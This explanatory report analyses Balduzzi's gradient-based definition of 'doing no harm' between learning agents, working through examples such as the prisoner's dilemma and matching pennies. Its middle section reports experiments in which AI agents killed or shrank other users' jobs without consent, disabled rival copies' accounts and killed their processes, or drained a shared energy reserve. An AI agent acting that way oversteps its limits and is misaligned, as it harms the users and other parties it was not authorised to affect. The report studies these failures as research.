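# Defining safe interaction between learning agents as doing no harm

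## Learning agents, their losses and the idea of doing no harm

A learning agent is a program that gets better at a task by adjusting numbers inside it. When several agents share a computer, a road or a market, one agent's adjustments can change how well the others do. By one standard, borrowed from medicine, agents interact safely if no agent's learning makes any other agent worse off. *Strongly-Typed Agents are Guaranteed to Interact Safely* (Balduzzi, 2017) defines this standard mathematically for agents that learn by gradient descent, the method of small downhill steps that trains most neural networks. The definition uses the calculus of slopes and a little game theory, which studies situations where each party's result depends on what the others do.

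### Two agents with one number each

Suppose two agents run their work on one computer. Agent 1 chooses how much computing time to draw and calls the amount x; agent 2 chooses y. Each agent has a *loss*, a number it tries to make small. (Economists usually speak of payoffs, which are losses with the sign reversed.) Let the losses be

ℓ₁(x, y) = (x − 2)² + 2y

ℓ₂(x, y) = (y − 2)² + 2x

The squared term represents the agent's own work, which goes best when the agent draws exactly two units. The other term is the slowdown caused by its neighbour's use. Because each agent's loss depends on both choices, the situation is a *game*, which consists of a set of agents, a loss for each, and a rule about who controls which numbers. The two choices together, (x, y), form the *joint action*, written **w**. The same definitions apply to a pair of neural networks, where **w** might have billions of entries.

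Suppose the agents start at **w** = (1, 1), where each loss equals 3. The *gradient* of a loss is its list of slopes, one for each entry of **w**. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that entry increases slightly and the others stay fixed. At (1, 1) the gradient of ℓ₁ is (−2, 2), so agent 1's loss falls at a rate of 2 per unit as x increases and rises at the same rate as y increases. In *gradient descent*, an agent multiplies the slopes for the entries it controls by a small step size and subtracts the results from those entries. Agent 1 controls only x, so with a step size of 0.1 it subtracts 0.1 × (−2) from x, which takes x from 1 to 1.2.

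For a short step, the change in a loss is close to the distance moved times the slope. This *first-order approximation* predicts that ℓ₁ will fall by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. It actually falls by 0.36, because the slope flattens along the way. Making the step a tenth as long shrinks the error to about a hundredth of its size, so for very small steps the slopes alone determine whether a loss goes up or down.

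The gradient of ℓ₂ at (1, 1) is (2, −2), so agent 2's loss rises by 2 for each unit that agent 1 adds to x. Agent 1's step of 0.2 therefore raises that loss by a further 0.4.

This calculation gives one number, the *inner product* of two lists, which is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Subtracting a small positive multiple of a list **u** from **w** changes any loss by roughly minus that multiple times the inner product of **u** with the gradient of the loss. The loss therefore falls if the inner product is positive, rises if it is negative, and does not change to first order if it is zero. If the two lists are drawn as arrows, the angle between them is smaller than 90 degrees when the inner product is positive and larger than 90 degrees when it is negative.

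The inner product of two gradients shows whether a small gradient step on one loss lowers or raises the other. At (1, 1) the inner product of (−2, 2) and (2, −2) is −8. If both agents could adjust both numbers, as happens when two tasks train one shared network, a small gradient step that lowered either loss would raise the other. In the computer-sharing game agent 1 moves only x, so only the first entries count. Their product is (−2) × 2 = −4, which is still negative, and 0.1 × 4 is the 0.4 that agent 2 loses.

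With the same two loss formulas as before, agent 1's learning can harm or help agent 2, depending on where the agents start. At (3, 3), where both are drawing more than they can use, the slope of agent 1's loss in x is +2, so its step reduces x and agent 2 benefits.

### Where the steps lead

From (1, 1), agent 1 alone can gain by learning. When both agents learn, both lose.

| Joint action | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ |
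|---|---|---|
| Start: (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Agent 1 steps alone: (1.2, 1) | 2.64 | 3.40 |
| Both agents step: (1.2, 1.2) | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| After many steps, close to (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |

The resting point (2, 2) is a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint action from which no agent can lower its own loss by changing only its own part. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the concept for games with any number of players. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for any agent. Moving from (2, 2) back to (1, 1) would cut each loss from 4 to 3. Economists call this a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, though a weaker sense of the term covers any change that makes no one worse off. Neither agent can bring about the improvement alone, and gradient descent leads away from (1, 1).

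Under broad conditions, gradient descent on a single loss settles at a local minimum, a point lower than everything near it, and the falling loss measures progress. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) explains why this no longer holds with several losses. When every agent descends its own loss at once, their combined movement need not decrease any single function. The agents may circle forever, and no single number measures the group's progress.

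### Why interaction needs a criterion of its own

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents that perform well separately may not perform well together, yet developers build and test AI systems in isolation. They argue that even capable, *aligned* agents, which act on the values and preferences of the person or organisation they serve, can produce disastrous results together when their objectives are very similar. In a small experiment, the researchers trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Although both models had the same aim and each had learned a good rule, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations when put on the same road. Unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40.

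Competition for scarce resources is a second source of trouble. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, each working for a different user, with a single coordinating agent working for all the users. In one of their four environments, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the value of the best possible plan. A team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30%, and a team that could not achieved 7%. Part of the gap came from agents that did nothing, particularly in the larger teams.

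Some agents also killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Agents built on GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Claude Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. (Another Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.) Runs with interference usually finished work of greater total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Harm to one user can evidently accompany a higher total for the group, which matters when comparing doing no harm with maximising welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs.

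Agents can also harm each other indirectly, by depleting a resource they share. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a model in charge of four electricity users with a common energy reserve that refills over time. Each copy had instructions to keep its own service going but none to preserve the reserve, and the copies could not communicate. When total demand stayed within what the reserve could replace, all three model families tested preserved it. When demand was 20% above that limit, early requests averaged 1.21 times the reserve's maximum refill rate. Between rounds 5 and 7, the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest, and later service got worse for all four users.

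This looks like the computer-sharing game above, but self-interest explains less of the failure. The researchers calculated that four purely self-interested users would have kept the reserve going if they gave enough weight to their own future service. The agents behaved as if they were impatient, and over the whole run they failed by their own objective as well as the group's.

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the other two. The copies disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that found and killed competing processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Anthropic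 concluded that coordination does not automatically follow from making models more intelligent or aligning them individually. Developers do not currently train language-model agents to handle strategic dealings with competing or adversarial agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

None of these experiments tests Balduzzi's definition. The agents acted on plain-language instructions, and the trouble came from their actions during a run, with no gradient steps involved. The experiments do establish that good conduct between agents is a separate property, which testing each agent alone will miss. They also show that the idea of damage is unsettled. The energy experiment compared outcomes with a calculated ideal, while *Worse Together* compared the group with a single coordinator and judged interference between users by whether the victim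 had consented. A general criterion would have to define damage before the experiment was run.

### Balduzzi's proposal

Balduzzi opened the 2017 paper with the motto "First, do no harm" and offered the principle as common sense. More and more neural networks were being trained and used, and he expected large savings from treating them as a population in which networks reuse each other's parts, instead of as isolated programs. This raised the question of when someone can adapt the weights (the adjustable numbers) of a network trained on one problem to another problem without spoiling what they did before. A network that learns a new task may unlearn features that only the old task needed. Balduzzi gave the example of a system that adapted network components to new tasks with a genetic algorithm, a method of random variation and selection, and had to keep resetting components to undo the damage.

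Questions of this kind belong to mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested parties produce good results. Mechanism design is hard with people because their aims are unclear and how they pursue them is even less clear. Neural networks, by contrast, have explicit losses and follow gradients. Balduzzi therefore took gradient descent as given and asked when agents that use it would not harm one another. The "types" in his title come from programming languages, where a type checker can reject a faulty program before it runs. He wanted a similar check for learning problems that would certify some combinations as safe to train together and flag others for separation.

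A step is safe if, to first order, it increases no agent's loss. A game is safe if gradient descent gives every agent a safe step at every joint action the game allows. The computer-sharing game is unsafe because at least one agent's step from (1, 1) is unsafe, even though the steps from (3, 3) are harmless.

This precision narrows the definition's scope. Balduzzi acknowledged that his notion of safety was narrower than that of researchers concerned with the risks of AI to society, and he left applications to future work. He argued that the broader project needs a foundation, so someone has to work out what safety means when the agents' objectives and learning algorithms are fully specified. That is reasonable, but agents like those in the 2026 experiments fall outside this case because nobody has written down their losses, so a result about gradient steps applies to them only by analogy.

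Even in the settings it covers, the proposal leaves three questions to settle. The first is what exactly it requires of an agent's step, and how a game benefits when agents meet that requirement. The second is whether an increase in loss matches what people ordinarily mean by harm. The third is how the standard compares with other accounts of good behaviour among learning agents, several of which are also called safety.

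## The formal definition of a safe step and a safe game

Balduzzi puts the no-harm condition into one inequality. Suppose the joint action is **w** and agent m is about to change it. The agent chooses a list of numbers **ξ** (the Greek letter xi), with one entry for each entry of **w**, and subtracts from **w** the part of the list that falls on numbers it controls. The step is safe if

⟨πₘ(**ξ**), ∇ℓₙ(**w**)⟩ ≥ 0 for every agent n.

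The angle brackets stand for the inner product, and ∇ℓₙ(**w**) is the gradient of agent n's loss at **w**. The symbol πₘ is a *projection* that keeps the entries agent m controls and sets the others to zero. In the computer-sharing game at (1, 1), π₁ turns agent 1's gradient from (−2, 2) into (−2, 0), so only the first entries counted in the inner product, which was −4.

The inequality follows from the first-order approximation. If agent m subtracts η times πₘ(**ξ**), where η (eta) is a small positive step size, agent n's loss becomes

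ℓₙ(**w**) − η ⟨πₘ(**ξ**), ∇ℓₙ(**w**)⟩ + an error that shrinks with η².

If the inner product is not zero, the middle term outweighs the error when η is small enough. Only its sign matters, so multiplying agent n's loss by ten makes no difference, and nobody has to decide how one agent's loss compares with another's.

The definition counts an inner product of exactly zero as safe, so it permits a little real harm to an agent already at its optimum. Suppose agent 1 controls x, and the losses are ℓ₁ = (x − 1)² and ℓ₂ = x² (the example is not Balduzzi's). At x = 0, ℓ₂ is at its minimum and its slope is zero, so the inner product is zero and agent 1's step is safe. Yet any move away from 0 raises ℓ₂. A step size of 0.1 takes x to 0.2 and ℓ₂ from 0 to 0.04. The definition allows this because Balduzzi requires only that a step do no "infinitesimal" harm. The next step is unsafe, because the inner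 product at x = 0.2 is −0.64.

"Every agent n" includes the agent that moves. Gradient descent always passes this part of the test, because the inner product of πₘ(∇ℓₘ) with ∇ℓₘ is a sum of squares. Other learning rules can fail it. For example, Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) adjusted the agents' gradients to help the group settle at a stable point, and acknowledged that the adjustment may lead a player to increase its own loss.

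A game is safe if the inequality holds for every agent m when **ξ** is that agent's own gradient, ∇ℓₘ. Balduzzi does not specify in the formal statement which joint actions this must hold for, but in his first worked case he requires it for all values of both agents' actions. This makes safety a demanding requirement. With ten agents, there are 90 pairs of a mover and a possible victim, and all 90 inner products must be non-negative at every joint action the game allows.

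### Who controls which numbers

In a *block game*, the usual kind, each agent has its own separate entries of **w**, as in the computer-sharing example. In an *open game*, every agent can change every entry, so the projections leave the gradients unchanged and the test compares whole gradients. Several tasks that train one shared network form an open game.

A block game is trivially safe if each agent's loss depends only on the numbers that agent controls, because no agent's step can then change another agent's loss and all the cross terms are zero. Balduzzi calls such games decomposable and treats them as a degenerate case, since they are separate problems.

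Whether an agent's step is safe can depend on which variables it controls, even when the losses stay the same. Let ℓ₁ = x + 3y and ℓ₂ = −x + 2y, an example chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from Balduzzi. The gradients are (1, 3) and (−1, 2) everywhere. If agent 1 controls only x, it lowers x, which raises ℓ₂, and the inner product is −1. If agent 1 controls both variables, it also lowers y, three times as fast. The fall in y reduces ℓ₂ by more than the fall in x raises it, so the inner product is −1 + 6 = 5 and the step is safe.

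When two agents' entries together make up all of **w**, the inner product in the open game is always the sum of the two inner products in the block game. A pair of losses that is safe as a block game is therefore also safe as an open game, but the converse can fail. With three agents, a game that is safe as a block game may be unsafe as an open one, because agents 1 and 2 can now conflict over entries that only agent 3 used to control.

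### Safe steps, safe algorithms and safe games

"Safe" can describe a step at a single joint action or a whole game. Balduzzi also applies it to algorithms, which are rules that pick **ξ** at each joint action. An algorithm is safe for a given loss if every step it picks is safe. His example is Newton's method in a game with one agent, where the agent can harm only itself.

Newton's method divides the slope by the *curvature*, the rate at which the slope changes, so the agent takes smaller steps where the loss bends more sharply. When the agent has one number to adjust, the inner product of the step with the gradient is the slope squared divided by the curvature, which is positive wherever the curvature is. When it has many, the curvatures form a square table called the Hessian, and the step is the inverse of the Hessian multiplied by the gradient. Balduzzi proved that Newton's method is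 safe if the loss is *strictly convex*, which here means that it curves upward in every direction.

Without that condition, the method can raise the loss. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, illustrated this with the function 5x² − y². This loss curves upward along x and downward along y, and both slopes are zero at the origin, which makes the origin a *saddle point*. At (0.1, 1), a starting point chosen for this report, the loss is −0.95, the gradient is (1, −2) and the curvatures are 10 and −2. Newton's method subtracts (0.1, 1), which lands on the saddle point and raises the loss to 0. The inner product of the gradient and the subtracted vector is 0.1 − 2 = −1.9, which is negative, so the step is unsafe. A gradient step of size 0.1 from the same point moves to (0, 1.2) and lowers the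 loss to −1.44.

Downward curvature is too common in practice to ignore. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 787 million parameters and found persistent negative curvature in all the runs they examined. Balduzzi's result about Newton's method gives no assurance when curvature is negative.

He showed that two methods related to gradient descent, the natural gradient and mirror descent, are safe under weaker conditions on the loss, because they rescale the gradient only by positive factors. These results again concern only an agent's own loss. An algorithm that never harms the agent using it can still harm other agents, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma.

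### The prisoner's dilemma

Two agents each either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a loss of 1, and if both defect, each has a loss of 2. If only one defects, the defector's loss is 0 and the cooperator's is 3. Let x and y be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 cooperate. Averaging over the four outcomes gives

ℓ₁ = 2 + x − 2y

ℓ₂ = 2 + y − 2x

Balduzzi does not treat this game, but his test is easy to apply to it. The slope of agent 1's loss in x, the number it controls, is 1, so gradient descent lowers x. The slope of ℓ₂ in x is −2, and the inner product is 1 × (−2) = −2. With a step size of 0.1, agent 1 cuts its own loss by 0.1 and adds 0.2 to agent 2's. Because the losses are linear, these changes are exact and the slopes are the same everywhere. Agent 1's step is therefore unsafe at every joint action, and by symmetry so is agent 2's.

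Whatever learning method agent 1 uses, it can pass the test only by leaving x unchanged, because lowering x harms agent 2 and raising x harms agent 1, whose losses also count. The test also blocks improvement once the two agents have reached mutual defection at (0, 0). If both raised their probability of cooperating by 0.1, each agent's loss would fall from 2 to 1.9, but each agent's step fails the test because, taken alone, it would increase that agent's own loss. The definition applies to one agent's step at a time, so it can't classify a joint move as safe.

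At the corner (0, 0), there is also a small mismatch between the inequality and the actual outcome. Another step of 0.1 would take x to −0.1, which is not a probability. When a step leaves the feasible set, Balduzzi maps the result back to the nearest allowed point, here x = 0. Nothing has moved, so nobody is worse off, but the inner product is still −2.

Agents that repeat the game can respond to earlier rounds, so the one-round calculation is not enough to predict how they will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the same numbers in an endlessly repeated version. Each agent adjusted five probabilities, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents that followed their own exact gradients ended with an average loss of 1.98 per round, close to the loss of 2 from mutual defection.

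### How small a step has to be

The losses in the prisoner's dilemma are linear, so it doesn't show a difficulty that arises with curved losses. Suppose agent 1 controls x, the losses are ℓ₁ = (x − 2)² and ℓ₂ = (x − 1)², and x starts at 0. The slopes are −4 and −2, and their product is 8, so agent 1's step is safe. The table compares agent 2's actual loss with the loss predicted from the slopes. Neither the example nor the table is from Balduzzi.

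| Step size | New x | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ predicted | ℓ₂ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.56 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.16 | −3.8 | 1.96 |

With a step size of 0.1, both agents gain. With a step size of 0.6, agent 1 still gains a lot, but agent 2's loss nearly doubles because x overshoots the value that is best for agent 2 and ends up farther from it than before. The direction counts as safe under the definition in both cases.

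A standard result called the descent lemma, proved in the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025), limits how wrong the prediction can be. After a move, a loss is at most its first-order prediction plus L/2 times the squared length of the move, where L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. Write **g** for πₘ(∇ℓₘ), the part of its gradient that agent m acts on, and ‖**g**‖² for its squared length. Applying the lemma to agent n's loss (a step that neither the notes nor Balduzzi take) shows that agent m's update cannot raise that loss if

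η ≤ 2⟨**g**, ∇ℓₙ⟩ / (Lₙ‖**g**‖²).

In the example, the limit is (2 × 8)/(2 × 16) = 0.5, which matches the step size in the table at which agent 2's loss is unchanged. For the mover's own loss, the formula reduces to 2/Lₘ. For another agent's loss, the limit also depends on the angle between the two gradients and shrinks towards zero as that angle approaches 90 degrees. A step size that helps one neighbour may therefore hurt another, even when the step is safe for both under the definition.

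Real training often uses steps large enough for this to matter. In gradient descent on a full dataset, the largest curvature tends to rise until it hovers around 2/η, where the descent lemma stops guaranteeing that even the learner's own loss will fall. Using a version of this test suited to modern optimisers, Cai and colleagues found that much language-model pretraining runs at a similar limit, though not when the step size or the batch of examples behind each step is small enough. The training loss still falls over longer stretches, even without the guarantee. But each of these runs minimises a single loss, so their success is no evidence about what such steps would do to another learner's loss.

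Like the computer-sharing game, this one is unsafe although some of its steps are safe. The gradients conflict everywhere between x = 1 and x = 2. At x = 1.5, for example, the slopes are −1 and +1. If the rules limited x to the range from 0 to 1, the same two losses would make a safe game.

### The premises, and the agents that do not meet them

The definition assumes that every loss is known and has slopes, or gradients. Reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from rewards, usually lack a formula for the loss, and Balduzzi says that gradients are typically unavailable in such problems. However, *Smooth markets* (2020) notes that gradient estimates can replace gradients in practice. A standard estimate in reinforcement learning is the *policy gradient*. The agent plays many times, and after each round it makes the actions it took more likely if the round went well and less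 likely if it went badly. When Foerster and colleagues replaced exact gradients with such estimates, the average loss in the repeated prisoner's dilemma was again 1.98.

The cross terms can also be estimated. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) point out that weighting agent 1's actions by how well agent 2 did gives an approximate direction for improving agent 2's result through agent 1's parameters. The inner product of that direction with agent 1's planned update estimates the quantity in Balduzzi's inequality. This requires agent 2's rewards during training but not agent 2's parameters, since the projection discards every entry that agent 1 does not control. Developers who train all the agents together can supply those rewards, but rival companies whose agents meet in a market probably would not.

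*Evolution strategies*, which *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) applies to language models, are a cruder method that needs no formula. They add random noise to the weights, measure the reward and combine the results into an approximate gradient. The same trials could approximate every agent's gradient if someone recorded every agent's loss. All these estimates are noisy, however, and the noise can flip the sign of the inner product when its true value is close to zero.

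A step's effect can also be measured directly instead of predicted from slopes. For tasks that share a network, *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) applies one task's gradient step and compares another task's loss before and after. This catches the overshoot in the table above, which an inner product misses, but it cannot certify that a game is safe because it covers only the steps that someone has tried. Such scores can also be unstable. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026), which uses gradient alignment, reports that the score for a pair of tasks varies so much between steps that only an average over training is reliable. An average is useful for deciding which tasks to train together, but it can hide the individual harmful steps that the definition forbids.

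The premise that agents use gradient descent often fails, even for neural networks. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the standard optimiser for language models is AdamW, and some frontier models use a newer one called Muon. Both start from gradients but change the direction of the step. AdamW divides each entry by a running measure of that entry's size. According to *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), Muon keeps the directions in a matrix of gradients but evens out their strengths.

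Changing the direction of a step can change whether it is safe. Suppose, in an open game, that agent 1's gradient is (4, −1) and agent 2's is (1, 3). Their inner product is 4 − 3 = 1, so plain gradient descent is safe. If AdamW divides agent 1's gradient by running sizes of 4 and 1, its step follows (1, −1). The inner product is then 1 − 3 = −2, so the step is unsafe. Balduzzi's test of a single step still applies because it accepts any **ξ**, but his definition of a safe game does not. A game that meets that definition is therefore not guaranteed to be safe for agents trained with AdamW.

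Some language-model agents learn without gradient steps. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep their weights frozen and rewrite their own prompts, memories or control code. In one test, the agent first practised requests with missing details, where it had to ask the user for them, and then complete requests, where needless questions lowered its score. A method that rewrites a shared part of the prompt raised success on the first kind by 15.5 percentage points, then lost 13 of those points while it learned the second kind. Learning the second task harmed performance on the first, and a before-and-after comparison measures that harm well. But an edit to written instructions has no infinitesimal version, so there is no inner product to compute.

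The definition equates harm with an increase in an agent's loss from its value just before the step, which is only one possible baseline. It also assumes that the loss captures what matters to whoever the agent serves. A reinforcement learner at least has a written reward, although that reward may be a poor stand-in for what its designer wanted. For a language-model agent that books travel or shares a server on a user's behalf, the training loss doesn't measure how well the user fares, and an update could leave it unchanged while the user's position got worse.

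Finally, the definition applies to each agent separately, so one agent's gain cannot offset another's loss. If a step greatly benefits 99 agents and slightly raises the loss of one, it is unsafe. This is a choice of standard, so no kind of learner can falsify it, but it has a drawback among agents that learn to retaliate. Piche and colleagues trained language models with a rule that adds a term to the ordinary update. The term favours actions that also help agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing well, and actions that harm agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing badly. An update in which the second effect dominates would be unsafe. In the three games they tested, ordinary training led the models to play greedily, while the models trained with the added term earned higher joint payoffs and could not be exploited by greedy opponents. Because the definition tests one step at a time, it does not count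 the better behaviour that an update brings about later.

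## What safety guarantees and which games have it

One safe step harms nobody, and in a safe game this extends to a whole course of learning. Suppose all the agents learn at once, in steps so small that the joint action traces a smooth path, called the *gradient flow*. Agent m then changes its entries with velocity −πₘ(∇ℓₘ), and agent n's loss changes over time at the rate

dℓₙ/dt = −Σₘ ⟨πₘ(∇ℓₘ), ∇ℓₙ⟩,

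where the sum runs over every agent m, including n. Each term in the sum is one of the inner products from the definition of safety. In a safe game none of them is negative, so no agent's loss ever rises along the path. The term for m = n is the squared length of agent n's own gradient, so agent n's loss falls at least that fast.

For example, suppose agent 1 controls x and has loss x² + 3y², while agent 2 controls y and has loss 2x² + y². At (1, 1), the slope of each agent's loss in its own variable is 2, so x and y both fall at a rate of 2. Agent 1's loss falls at a rate of 16, of which 4 comes from its own learning and 12 from agent 2's.

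Balduzzi proves convergence using a weighted sum of the agents' losses, Φ = Σₙ αₙℓₙ, where each weight αₙ is positive. While any agent's own gradient is nonzero, Φ falls at a rate of at least Σₙ αₙ‖πₙ(∇ℓₙ)‖². Smooth losses cannot fall without limit in a bounded region, so the agents' own gradients must shrink to zero. If each loss is also *convex* in the numbers its agent controls (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), an agent whose own gradient is zero is at the bottom of its bowl and cannot gain by moving. When this is true of every agent, the joint action is a Nash equilibrium. Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper states that gradient descent converges to a Nash equilibrium in safe convex games with smooth losses.

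This would be valuable because finding a Nash equilibrium is often computationally intractable, even when every loss is convex. In a safe game, ordinary learning would find one without making any agent worse off along the way. The equilibrium might still be poor, because an agent that is indifferent to the number it controls won't change it, even when a change would help everyone else.

### Play that goes in circles

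Balduzzi's example of a game that does not converge has losses ℓ₁ = xy and ℓ₂ = −xy, with agent 1 controlling x and agent 2 controlling y. The Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). The slopes of the two losses in x are y and −y, so their inner product is −y² and agent 1's step is unsafe wherever y is not zero. Under gradient flow, x changes at the rate −y and y changes at the rate x. The velocity (−y, x) is at right angles to the line from the origin to (x, y), so the distance from the origin never changes and the agents circle forever. With a finite step size η, each round of simultaneous steps multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², so the agents spiral outward.

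Balduzzi and colleagues relate this to classical mechanics, where an orbiting body keeps its total energy constant. In this game the conserved quantity is half the squared distance from the origin.

Such a loop cannot occur in a safe game. A full circuit would return every loss to its starting value, but the loss of any agent that moved would have fallen, and nothing could have raised it again.

Opposed interests do not always produce a loop. Balduzzi and colleagues also give an example with losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²), which always sum to zero. The inner product for agent 1's step is −4x², so the game is unsafe. But agent 1 settles at x = 0, while agent 2 pushes y away from 0 until it reaches whatever limit the game sets. So safety may be enough to stop agents circling, but it is not necessary.

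### The edge of the feasible set

Theorem 1 requires the feasible set, the set of allowed joint actions, to be bounded, and agents in a safe game often end up at its edge. In an example from *Smooth markets*, one agent chooses x, the other chooses y, and each receives xy minus a small penalty on the square of its own number. The point (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium, but agents that start at (1, 1) move away from (0, 0) at an accelerating rate, because each agent's increase makes a further increase more profitable for the other. Without the penalty, the two payoffs are identical and the game is safe, but both numbers still grow without bound. If the rules restrict both numbers to between −1 and 1, the agents stop at the corner (1, 1).

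Balduzzi illustrates the edge with a game on a disc. Agent 1 controls x and has loss x + 2y, and agent 2 controls y and has loss 2x + y. The joint action must satisfy x² + y² ≤ 1. Both cross terms equal 2, so the game is safe. Each agent lowers its loss by making its own variable as low as possible, so the Nash equilibria are all the points on the lower left quarter of the circle. Gradient descent ends on that quarter, as Balduzzi says.

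Yet one agent can be worse off at the end. Suppose the agents start on the circle at about (−0.45, −0.89), where agent 1's loss is −2.24, its lowest on the disc. Both agents push their numbers down at the same speed, and the rule that returns them to the nearest allowed point makes them slide along the circle to about (−0.71, −0.71). Agent 1's loss rises to −2.12, while agent 2's falls from −1.79 to −2.12. The definition does not cover this harm because it applies only to the intended steps. On a disc, the range open to one agent depends on the other's choice, so correcting one agent's step can change the other agent's number.

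The problem disappears if x and y each have a fixed range, because an agent that reaches the end of its range stops and then harms nobody. But fixed ranges are not enough when an agent controls several numbers that depend on one another, as in the most familiar case in game theory.

### Adding a constant to matching pennies

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 has a loss of 1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, and agent 2's losses are the reverse. Now add 2 to every loss. The tables, with agent 1's choice setting the row and agent 2's choice the column, become

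A = [[3, 1], [1, 3]] for agent 1 and B = [[1, 3], [3, 1]] for agent 2.

The addition gives neither agent a reason to play differently. Candogan, Menache and colleagues call two games strategically equivalent if each agent's payoffs differ only by amounts that its own choice cannot affect (*Flows and Decompositions of Games*, 2010). Such games have the same Nash equilibria (*A geometric decomposition of finite games*, 2024). Here the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose at random with equal odds.

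Let agent 1 show heads with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Game theorists call such probabilities a *mixed strategy*, and Balduzzi's formulas treat it as a list with one entry per choice, (p, 1 − p) for agent 1. The slope of a loss in one of these entries is the average loss from that choice. For agent 1's loss the slopes are 1 + 2q for heads and 3 − 2q for tails. Agent 2's loss has the same two slopes in the opposite order, because agent 2 gains when agent 1 loses. The inner product for agent 1's step is therefore

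2(1 + 2q)(3 − 2q),

which lies between 6 and 8 for every probability q. The one for agent 2's step is 2(1 + 2p)(3 − 2p), with the same range. By the wording of Balduzzi's definition the game is safe. Its losses are smooth and convex and its feasible set is bounded, so by Theorem 1 the agents should converge.

They do not. Agent 1 cannot raise the probability of heads without lowering that of tails by the same amount, so what matters is the difference between the two slopes. Its loss has slope 4q − 2 in p, and agent 2's loss has slope 2 − 4q. Their product is

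−4(2q − 1)²,

which is negative except at q = ½. Under gradient flow p changes at the rate 2 − 4q and q at the rate 4p − 2, so play circles the equilibrium (½, ½) just as it circled the origin in the game with losses xy and −xy. The table follows one circuit.

| p | q | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

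At all four points, the inner product from the two-entry lists is 7.5 and the product of the slopes in p is −1. Each agent's loss rises and falls by half a unit twice per circuit, although the inner product suggests that learning helps both agents.

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed gradient learning in all games with two agents and two choices each, and confirmed the circling. The shape of the path depends on two numbers, u and u′, one for each agent. Each is the sum of the payoffs on one diagonal of that agent's table minus the sum on the other, so adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change it. If uu′ is negative, the paths are ellipses, at least until they reach the edge of the strategy space. In matching pennies uu′ is −16, with or without the added 2. Singh and colleagues also proved that the agents' average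 payoffs approach those of a Nash equilibrium even when their strategies never settle, so each agent's average loss in matching pennies with the added 2 tends to 2.

Other games can pass the test falsely, as matching pennies does. If no entry in any agent's table is negative, all the slopes are averages of non-negative numbers, so no inner product between them can be negative. Adding a large enough constant to the losses therefore makes any game of this type pass the unadjusted test. The prisoner's dilemma passes without an added constant if each agent's action is a list of two probabilities, but it fails everywhere if each agent adjusts a single probability.

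The proof fails in the part of Balduzzi's appendix that covers the edge of the feasible set. Balduzzi argues there that learning leads to a critical point of Φ, where no small allowed move lowers Φ to first order, and that convexity makes every such point a Nash equilibrium. But the two losses in the altered game always add up to 4, so with equal weights Φ is constant and every joint action is a critical point, although only one is an equilibrium. This counterexample does not come from the published literature, and no correction seems to have appeared. The publisher's page for the paper shows no erratum, and Balduzzi and colleagues cited the paper a year later without amending the theorem.

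The remedy is to measure slopes only along directions in which an agent can move. *Large Population Potential Games* (Sandholm, 2009) does this for a related class of games by subtracting the average payoff from each entry in a list of payoffs, which leaves only the differences between choices. For matching pennies, this gives −2(2q − 1)² rather than −4(2q − 1)². The sign is the same, and the factor of 2 comes from writing the strategy as two entries instead of one number.

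With that change, the theorem can be repaired for games in which each agent has its own fixed, convex feasible set. The repaired version replaces each agent's gradient step with the movement the agent actually makes, including at the edge of its set. A game is safe if no such movement raises any agent's loss to first order. In a safe game, each agent's loss falls at least as fast as the square of that agent's speed. The agents can stop only where none of them has an allowed downhill move, and if the losses are convex, any such point is a Nash equilibrium.

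### Recognising a safe game

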